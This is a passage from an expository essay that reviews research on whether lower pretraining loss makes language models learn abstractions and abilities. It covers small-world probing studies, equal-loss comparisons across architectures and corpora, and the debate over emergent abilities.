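Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process emits x and moves from state i to state j, and P(x) is the overall probability of x under the old belief. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the new belief assigns probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to a 0.

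The example also shows why a model trained only to predict the next token should keep information about later ones. After "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", but because the reader can't tell whether the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1 comes next. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after "010" must be 0 and the digit after "100" must be 1. A model that treated "01" and "10" as the same because they give the same prediction would have a higher loss one token later.

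Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other processes with three to five hidden states and used linear regression to look for the belief states in their activations. For one process, the belief states should in theory form a fractal inside a triangle, and the activations reproduced it closely. For the other, many different belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

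Of the four experiments, this one connects abstraction to loss most directly. For both processes, the regression became more accurate as the model's loss approached the theoretical minimum. This supports the claim that lower loss correlates with abstraction, though only for tiny worlds with two or three kinds of token. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations or test whether the models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer with hand-set parameters that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so even if minimal loss requires the information in those states, it doesn't require a linear representation.

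### Why the results differ

Whether low loss shows that a model has learned an abstraction depends largely on whether prediction requires it. In random Othello games, nearly every move depends on the board, and in Shai's processes a predictor that discards the belief state soon makes worse predictions. By contrast, a model can predict an undisturbed orbit without calculating a force. The taxi models fall in between. Legal turns depend on the intersection, but Beckmann and colleagues could sort 4,516 intersections into 104 groups, with the same legal turns at every intersection in a group, so a model that knows only the group can avoid illegal turns.

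The variety of the data also matters. Shortest paths, for example, rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. Training on random walks produced a much better map than training on shortest paths, and training on random Othello games produced a much better board than training on championship games. In both cases the more varied set was also far larger, so the table alone doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. But adding traffic to the shortest paths supplied 14 times as many tokens without improving compression, which suggests that quantity was not the main problem.

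The third difference is whether the test resembles the training data. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence, it has recovered the rules of the world. This result resembles the limit claim, but their condition also covers sequences that never occur in training. A model trained only on shortest paths could have zero excess loss on them and still fail badly after a detour, because no detour ever contributed to the loss. The limit claim therefore covers only situations that the training distribution includes, however rare.

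Models don't always fail outside their training distribution. Othello-GPT's predictions remained correct for boards that legal play cannot reach. But because the detour and force-law tests go outside the training distribution, failing them is weak evidence about whether accurately predicting the original data requires an abstraction. The failures show more clearly that low loss is a poor guarantee of how a model will behave on other data.

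### From small worlds to language models

Small models trained on narrow data may not represent large models trained on varied text. The orbit model's training data contained no text about forces, whereas a language model is trained on physics textbooks, in which the next word often depends on what the force is, as well as stories about wrong turns and accounts of comets. Abstractions that are useless for one narrow task may be worth learning when many kinds of text require them.

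Small worlds provide only limited evidence on this question. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, with similar internal features. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network, but the data were still lists of Othello moves.

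Vafa and colleagues tried their compression test on commercial and open language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. GPT-4 is now an old model and had been post-trained, so this result is weak evidence of what pretraining alone can achieve today.

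Small worlds are unusually favourable to learning abstractions, since the state matters at almost every step and researchers can generate as much data as they like. In ordinary text, many abstractions matter only rarely. Language also has far more possible states than a network has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect any belief states in a language model to be compressed. The random-walk taxi model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had only one city to learn and still confused intersections because their representations overlapped.

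## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

Outside small artificial worlds, researchers mostly use benchmark scores to judge what a language model has learned. If loss determined abilities, two models with the same loss would get the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on. The claim that loss determines abilities is stronger than the correlational claim that models with lower loss tend to have learned more abstractions. It is also easier to refute, because one pair of models with equal loss and clearly different abilities would be enough.

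### One curve for models of different sizes

In an early study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023), Mengzhou Xia and colleagues compared different sizes of OPT, Meta's family of language models, at matched perplexity. They concluded that perplexity strongly predicts in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Their evidence came from one model family and part of one collection of tasks.

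Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the idea more broadly. They first explain why it isn't obviously true. If ℓ is a model's loss on the correct answer y to a question x, the probability of that answer is

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ)

But ℓ covers only the answer, so two models with the same average pretraining loss could have very different values of ℓ.

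The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. All three used the same tokenizer, nearly the same design and the same corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. These covered six kinds of task in each language: answering trivia questions, choosing likely continuations of everyday events, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, school and professional exams, and maths word problems.

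On each benchmark, the scores from all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, but on most benchmarks they did not when plotted against computing power. So a small model trained on a lot of text performed like a larger one trained on less when their losses were equal.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run differ from finished models because developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The researchers therefore trained 28 more models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models' results also fell largely on shared curves, as did most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models and for Pythia. The one exception was the largest LLaMA model early in training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of smoothing in the published graphs.

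The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for both TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues. These correlations cover all of training, during which both loss and scores change enormously, so model size could have a small effect at a given loss without weakening them much. The conclusion that size has no effect is a judgement made by looking at the graphs.

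### Four tasks that stay at chance until a loss of 2.2

The correlation was weaker for MMLU (−0.804) and for C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions (−0.831). All three models did no better than guessing on four benchmarks until their loss fell to about 2.2: these two, the maths word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. After that, their scores rose steadily. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four. On the other eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start.

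Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are simply harder. RACE, one of the easier benchmarks, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but it supplies an article containing the answers.

Researchers dispute whether thresholds like this are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring, so the team also scored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways. The first was the probability of the correct option, which also began to rise only at the threshold. The second was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, added up over the options:

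Brier score = average over questions of Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

Here ŷⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better, and the models' scores improved before their loss reached the threshold. But on questions with four equally common answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 1/4 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement shows such learning only if it brings the score below 0.75. The models' scores fell below 0.75 only once their loss had passed the threshold. The researchers did not repeat this check on the maths problems.

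They propose to define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Earlier definitions referred to model size, but the two are related. If the amount of training text is fixed and loss falls with the number of parameters N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, then a loss threshold η corresponds to a size threshold:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smaller model can still acquire the ability if it trains on enough additional text to reach the same loss.

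The threshold also limits what we can infer from a difference in loss. A model whose loss falls from 2.6 to 2.3 predicts text considerably better, but in these experiments it would still perform at chance on all four tasks. The marginal claim therefore fails over that range, at least for the abilities those tasks measure. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the corpus and on a tokenizer with about 65,000 tokens, so we can't compare it with the loss of 1.94 that Hoffmann's formula gives for Chinchilla.

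### The training text sets the relation

Du and colleagues used one corpus for all the models they trained. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed the corpus and other parts of the training one at a time. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, partly from their own models of around 400 million parameters and partly from public ones. For each kind of model, they fitted a curve that relates loss on ordinary text to loss on the correct answers of a benchmark:

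L(task) ≈ K · (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(task)

The two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. If two kinds of model follow the same curve, models with equal loss on text also have equal loss on the task.

Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. The tokenizer made little difference, and the number of parameters, context length and optimisation settings made almost none. More surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the model was a transformer or Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

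The comparison includes six models that had each seen about 8 billion tokens. The first column of numbers is their loss on new text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the others are their losses on correct answers:

| Training text | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Llama (transformer) | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 4.46 |
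| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama (transformer) | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 5.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (transformer) | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 2.14 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 predict FineWeb-Edu about equally well, but the C4 models do better on PIQA's everyday physical tasks and worse on MMLU's exam questions. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu have a much lower loss on that text than the C4 models, but do worse on PIQA. So a lower loss on the same text doesn't guarantee better physical common sense when the models were trained on different corpora.

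These results are about loss on answers, which a model can lower without becoming better at choosing between them. Suppose a model doubles the probability of the correct option from 1% to 2%, and does the same for a wrong option. Its loss on the correct answer falls by one bit, but the two options are still equally probable. According to Du and colleagues, Xia's team observed something like this in OPT, where wrong answers also became more probable for most of training, and the probabilities of correct and wrong answers diverged only at the end. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own experiments, Mamba followed the curve closely on a set of science questions without ever scoring above chance.

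Lourie and colleagues rely on this work when they assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, an assumption they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence". The assumption is broader than the evidence, which covers only a particular set of tasks, none of which required a model to work through a mathematical problem.

The corpus may matter less if researchers measure loss on text that closely resembles the task. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) had a leading model write solutions to benchmark problems. They then measured a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on those solutions, giving more weight to tokens to which the leading model had assigned high probability, and used this loss to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. A formula fitted on one training corpus also worked well on a second corpus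 without adjustment. They had the resources to test only one such transfer, but the result fits what Fang and colleagues found about key tokens in long documents.

### Lower loss with worse mathematics

Du and colleagues listed routed transformers among the designs they had not tested. These are now usually called mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the internal representation of the token, the layer's output is

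y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is the i-th expert and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The weight is zero for all but the k experts with the highest scores. With 64 experts and k = 2, the layer stores 64 sub-networks but runs only two of them on any token. Adding experts therefore increases the total number of parameters while the number of active parameters, and so the computation per token, stays almost the same.

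Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. The models had between 8 and 256 experts per layer and used between 2 and 16 of them for each token. Adding experts always lowered the loss on both training and held-out text. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell.

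On GSM8K and its harder variant GSM-Plus, however, loss on the correct solutions fell at first as the number of experts grew, then rose even though pretraining loss was still falling. Accuracy on GSM8K could also get worse. Models that ran more experts on each token reached a lower pretraining loss before this happened. Among models with identical pretraining loss, those that used more computation per token were better at mathematics. A separate set of models trained mainly on Python code showed a similar pattern on programming tasks.

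This is close to Branwen's worry about models that only absorb more facts. Additional experts give a model more room to store facts, which lowers its loss and helps with trivia. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends instead on how much computation the model does per token and how much training each parameter receives. If the amount of text stays the same, adding experts means each one is trained on less of it. Accuracy on mathematics was highest at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters, or roughly 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. With more text, the best number of experts would probably be higher.

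The researchers also tried to improve the weaker models after pretraining. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to the GSM8K training problems. In another, they had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but the models with the lowest loss still did worse than some with higher loss. Reinforcement learning on a different set of maths problems gave the same result.

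The original corpus contained GSM8K training problems and synthetic problems based on them, so the team removed these and repeated the training. The pattern before reinforcement learning stayed the same, but some of the trends after it changed, and the researchers do not explain why. Sampling more answers made the decline smaller in models that ran eight experts per token and larger in models that ran two.

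These findings agree with Mayilvahanan's on HellaSwag, the main benchmark the two studies share, where loss predicts performance well regardless of model design. The studies otherwise chose different tasks, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Mayilvahanan's claim that architecture matters little.

The conflict with Du's results is harder to explain, because Du and colleagues did test mathematics, and their dense models used very different amounts of computation per token. One possible explanation is that a small dense model has to train on more tokens per parameter to match a larger one's loss. If computation per token and training per parameter both help with mathematics, the small model's extra training might roughly make up for its lower computation per token. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model lowers the loss but also reduces the training per parameter, so this offset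 doesn't occur.

### Equal loss after different training

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that two models with the same design, the same number of parameters and nearly the same loss can still differ because of how developers trained them. They studied models close to the lowest possible loss and found that some performed better than others after fine-tuning. They link this to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Models in flatter regions tended to adapt better to new tasks.

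Models with the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions on the training distribution, but they can compute them in different ways, some of which are more useful outside that distribution. Du and colleagues object that this theory applies only near the minimum loss, and large language models are usually far from it.

More recent experiments find similar differences in models that are not near the minimum. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied a single setting. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training:

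new parameters = updated parameters − γλ · old parameters

Here γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, which developers usually set to 0.1. The researchers pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters using various values of λ, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning, common sense and safety.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the usual strength gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, while strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the one with the lowest. In most other groups of models, lower loss tended to go with better results, but each group had at most ten models, so the correlations are uncertain.

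Stronger weight decay also made it easier to predict the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review from the models' activations with a linear probe. So a model with a slightly higher loss sometimes encoded these properties more accessibly. However, the comparison between loss and reasoning scores covers only fine-tuned models. It shows how readily each model learned something new, and the models' abilities before fine-tuning may still have been in line with their losses.

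Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention two other possible exceptions to their findings. Some public models that use the same parameters to read and predict tokens did not follow the usual curve. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues (2024) found that building a model gradually, by adding layers copied from a smaller version, changed its accuracy at a given perplexity.

### Basque with and without English

The clearest evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability comes from models that learned a new language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) took Llama 2, which Meta had trained almost entirely on English, and continued its pretraining on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. They trained one version with 20% English text in the additional training data and another with no English.

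They tested both versions on exam, trivia and reading questions in Basque, with one or more worked examples in the prompt. They also wrote a test of in-context learning that doesn't depend on any particular language. For example, a prompt might contain several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and then a final list without the answer. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to the final list.

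| Model | Basque perplexity | Basque questions (%) | Rule inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| after training on Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| after training on Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 13.66 | 29.52 | 49.23 |
| after training on Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.52 | 47.80 |
| after training on Basque only | 2.79 | 35.20 | 29.43 |

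The larger model predicted Basque slightly better when trained without English than with it, but scored 7 points lower on the Basque questions and 18 points lower on inferring rules. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3.1, which was already fairly good at Basque. The versions trained with English also did better in Arabic and Indonesian, though by less than 2 points on the Arabic questions.

Without English, the smaller model's ability to infer rules fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly. Its accuracy on Basque questions did not begin to lag until about 3,000 steps into training. Elhady and colleagues think the abrupt change of language made the model lose its ability to learn from examples, which later kept it from using the Basque it had learned. As evidence, they found that including English in only the first 10% of steps worked nearly as well for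 the Basque models as including it throughout.

Perplexity on Basque text could not reveal the damage, because the Basque corpus contains few lists of worked examples. Perplexity on English or mixed validation text might have revealed it. A low score on the questions is also ambiguous, because the model trained only on Basque may know many of the facts being tested but fail to infer the task from the examples in the prompt.

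### What has to stay fixed

A correlation between loss and ability is meaningful only if the losses are comparable, which requires the same held-out text and either the same tokenizer or a unit such as bits per byte. The held-out text should also resemble the tasks, since Basque perplexity predicted in-context learning poorly.

The training corpus has to stay the same too, including the proportion of each kind of text. Otherwise a model may have a lower loss because it was trained on more text of one kind, and be worse at tasks that depend on another. The Basque results suggest that the order of the text also matters, at least when a model is adapted to a new language.

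Models with equal loss can apparently differ considerably in architecture and still perform similarly on common sense and trivia. For loss to predict ability in mathematics and programming, researchers also need to control the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens per parameter. When Nakamura and colleagues added experts beyond a certain point, models with lower loss did worse at mathematics.

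Optimisation settings matter more if the comparison includes fine-tuning. In Han's experiment, a model with a loss almost 0.1 higher than another's did better after fine-tuning, so a small difference in loss between models trained with different settings is weak evidence about which will be more capable after fine-tuning.

Present evidence suggests that loss tracks benchmark scores well among dense models that differ only in size and training length, except on tasks where every model is still guessing. It is less certain that loss tracks abstractions, because models on the same loss-to-score curve might share the same surface cues. Equal scores also don't show that two models can do the same things. Nakamura and colleagues found that models with different numbers of experts solved partly different GSM8K problems.

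### Why leading commercial models cannot settle the question

The most capable models seem like the best test of whether lower loss brings more understanding, but their developers generally don't publish pretraining losses or describe the training text in detail. Published losses would also be hard to compare, since each company has its own tokenizer and validation text. Outsiders usually can't measure the loss themselves, because commercial services return answers rather than the probability of every token in a text they supply.

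Open models help only partly, because researchers can measure the loss of a base model such as Kimi-K2-Base on any text but can't hold its training corpus fixed while comparing it with another company's model. Many leading models are also mixtures of experts, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 (Nakamura et al.), and they differ in how many experts they have and how many they run at once.

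Post-training adds a second difficulty. Suppose one company's model scores 40% on a set of causal questions after pretraining and another's scores 55%. If post-training adds 35 points to the first and 10 to the second, the finished assistants score 75% and 65%, and anyone who sees only those scores will get the order of the pretrained models wrong. These gains could come from better use of abstractions the model already had, from new ones, or from practice on similar questions. Assistants also differ in how long they reason before they answer, which changes their scores without changing their parameters.

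We can't correct for post-training by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score, because some models benefit more than others. In Han's experiments, the same fine-tuning helped some models with higher loss more than models with lower loss. In Nakamura's, reinforcement learning raised scores but mostly preserved the differences between models that arose in pretraining. Both studies used far smaller models and much less post-training than commercial developers do.

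A clean comparison would need several large models that were trained on the same corpus, have published losses, and were tested before and after identical post-training. Open projects such as Marin's Delphi, which uses a single recipe, come closest.

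## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as loss falls

In Du's experiments, scores on four benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose steadily. Researchers call abilities that follow this pattern emergent, but the word combines three claims. The first is that the ability is new, meaning that models with higher loss lack it altogether. The second is that it appears abruptly, going from absent to reliable over a small drop in loss. The third is that it could not have been predicted from weaker models. Some of these can be true without the others. A child's first word, for example, is new and fairly abrupt, but parents can predict roughly when it will come.

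Branwen claims that lower loss brings understanding that weaker models lack. This requires new abilities to appear as loss falls, but they don't have to appear suddenly. If they do, the marginal claim is harder to defend, because many drops in loss would bring no new ability and a few would bring large gains.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They conclude that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted such abilities. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. According to *Emergence* (2025), an overview of the concept across the sciences, Wei's appendix lists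 137 emergent abilities.

One of their examples shows how hard it was to interpret a failure. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But PaLM, a later Google model with a similar architecture, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough.

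Factors besides size also matter. On 14 other tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain the difference.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token is right. Suppose a model writes each token of an answer by drawing from its own probabilities, and that it gives each correct token a probability p. The chance that a whole answer of k tokens is correct is then

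P(exact match) = p^k

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (bits) | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

For answers ten tokens long, exact-match accuracy rises from about 0.11 to 0.60 as accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, although nothing sudden has happened in the model. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions and seem to have no ability.

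Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe two of Schaeffer's experiments. In the first, the researchers scored GPT models' arithmetic by edit distance, the number of changes an answer needs to become correct, and the sharp jump became a gradual improvement. In the second, they made jumps appear in image models by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers fell as models got larger, even while accuracy was still near chance. But they couldn't predict from this when accuracy would start to rise. They also noted that many emergent tasks only require choosing from a few options, so the way long answers are scored can't be the full explanation.

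Partial credit can be misleading too. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912. A model that has only learned to estimate sums might answer 6,900, which gets half the digits right. Its score may improve smoothly as its estimates get better, but this would not show that it was gradually learning to add.

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a reply to Schaeffer, gives the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The jumps get higher gradually, but the athlete goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a short time. Long chains of reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin the result. Researchers could predict success by measuring each step, but they may not know what the steps are until a model has solved the task.

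### Jumps that remain

Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, 8% of the datasets with pronounced breakthroughs remained emergent by Schaeffer's own count, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Du's thresholds for exam questions also remained with continuous scoring.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) gives a clear example from the Pythia models, which had to finish copying a string of numbers that appeared earlier in the text. In a model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. This is the same probability used to compute the loss, so no scoring threshold is involved.

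The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens affect each prediction. The researchers copied the attention patterns of two heads from after the jump into the model from before it, and this alone produced most of the improvement. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, they steered the heads towards the right tokens from the start, and the long period without progress disappeared. So at least for these tasks, the model seems to learn abruptly because it makes little progress until a head attends to the right tokens.

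An ability can also be new because smaller models have too few layers for it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task in which each level of difficulty requires a minimum number of layers. A model with fewer layers would still lack this ability under a different scoring rule. But the task is artificial, so it doesn't show that jumps on ordinary benchmarks have the same cause.

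### Identical training with different results

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting parameters and the order of their training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

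At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that mostly succeeded and one of models that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. As models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

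A series with one model per size can therefore show a sudden jump when only the probability of learning a skill has changed. Suppose that 20% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 80% of large ones learn a skill. If researchers train one model of each size, there is a 64% chance that the results will switch once from failure to success as size increases. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which would make it look as if scale had destroyed the ability.

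Chance did not explain every failure. Models with one layer were perfect on the number lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide the models were. Successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish the smallest size at which a model can learn a skill from the often much larger size at which most models do.

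Their experiment on English questions is more relevant to abstraction. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Two rules fit every question in the training data. One is the correct English rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. The other depends only on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The rules differ on a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary would wrongly move "can".

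Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture of sentences, most followed the correct rule on all the test sentences, but some followed it on none. So chance partly determined whether a model learned an abstraction or a surface cue. Three-layer models were usually around 70% accurate, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. The role of chance weakens premise 4, that training finds the abstractions, though the test sentences were of a kind missing from the training questions, and the limit claim does not cover such cases.

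Larger language models are too expensive to train 80 times, so Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated training by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then continuing their training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. Their loss on MMLU answers also split, while their ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

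Since guessing gives 25% on MMLU, a score near zero means a model isn't choosing one of the options. The split therefore mostly reflected whether the models had learned the format of the test. It shows that runs with similar loss can differ sharply in what they can do, but it is weak evidence about how much of the subject matter they had learned.

The Pythia copying results come from full pretraining runs. Ten models of each size, trained with different random seeds, reached similar training losses but learned to copy at very different times, and some never did. Larger models learned earlier on average and were more likely to succeed. This fits the correlational claim if we read it as being about averages over many runs.

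### How many tasks improve predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often loss predicts test scores by a simple formula. They went back to the results of an earlier study with 46 tasks and looked for the relation

score = a · exp(c · L) + b

where L is the loss on a validation text and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose in a sudden S-shaped curve.

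Loss can still matter for the tasks in this 61%. A task with an S-shaped curve improves as loss falls, and a task without a trend may be too hard for every model in the sample. The range of models also matters. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second collection of models, apparently because those models' losses were too similar. CommonsenseQA changed in the other direction, from an irregular curve in the first collection to a smooth one in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer options.

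The 39% figure therefore applies to one collection of models and tasks, and better methods might raise it. Lourie and colleagues suggest in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poorly tuned training makes scaling laws harder to find for tasks, as it does for loss. Still, forecasters can't assume that an ability will follow a smooth trend just because the loss does.

### The order in which skills arrive

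Even if it is hard to predict when a model will learn each skill, the order in which it learns them may be more regular. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on four families of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%.

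The models learned to copy first. They generally learned to change letter case and word forms next, then to translate, and then to do harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs, and was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, which were trained on very different mixtures of ordinary language and code.

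This regularity depends on how we define learning. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They think the fixed threshold is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach half of its best score and still be bad at the task.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. The scoring may partly explain this order. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time will get both right only about 72% of the time if its errors are independent, so it would pass an 80% threshold on each step but not on the combination. The exceptions suggest that models sometimes do a composite task without going through the steps its designers had in mind.

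The loss falls smoothly throughout and does not show this order. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many independent directions a model's activations use. In the OLMo and Pythia families, this number dropped early in training, then grew, then shrank again, and the loss did not show these changes either.

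While the number of directions grew, the Pythia models' predictions became more like those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training text. This similarity levelled off as the number began to shrink, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA came after that. The sequence resembles Branwen's account, in which shallow patterns come first. But the evidence is correlational and TriviaQA tests memory for facts, so these results don't show that abstractions replaced phrase matching.

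### Can the scaling hypothesis be falsified?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law as developers use more computing power, which would be false if the loss stopped falling. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute the strong version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

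When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, a supporter of the strong version could say that the model needed more scale. PaLM's later success seemed to confirm this, but the supporter could have said the same thing if PaLM had failed too.

The objection applies to the general claim that new abilities will appear, but researchers have since made narrower predictions that could prove wrong. Du's threshold would be wrong if a model trained in the same way scored well on MMLU with a loss far above 2.2. The order found by Liu and colleagues would be wrong if new models regularly learned multi-step arithmetic before copying. Hu's forecasts of test scores later in a training run could have been badly wrong.

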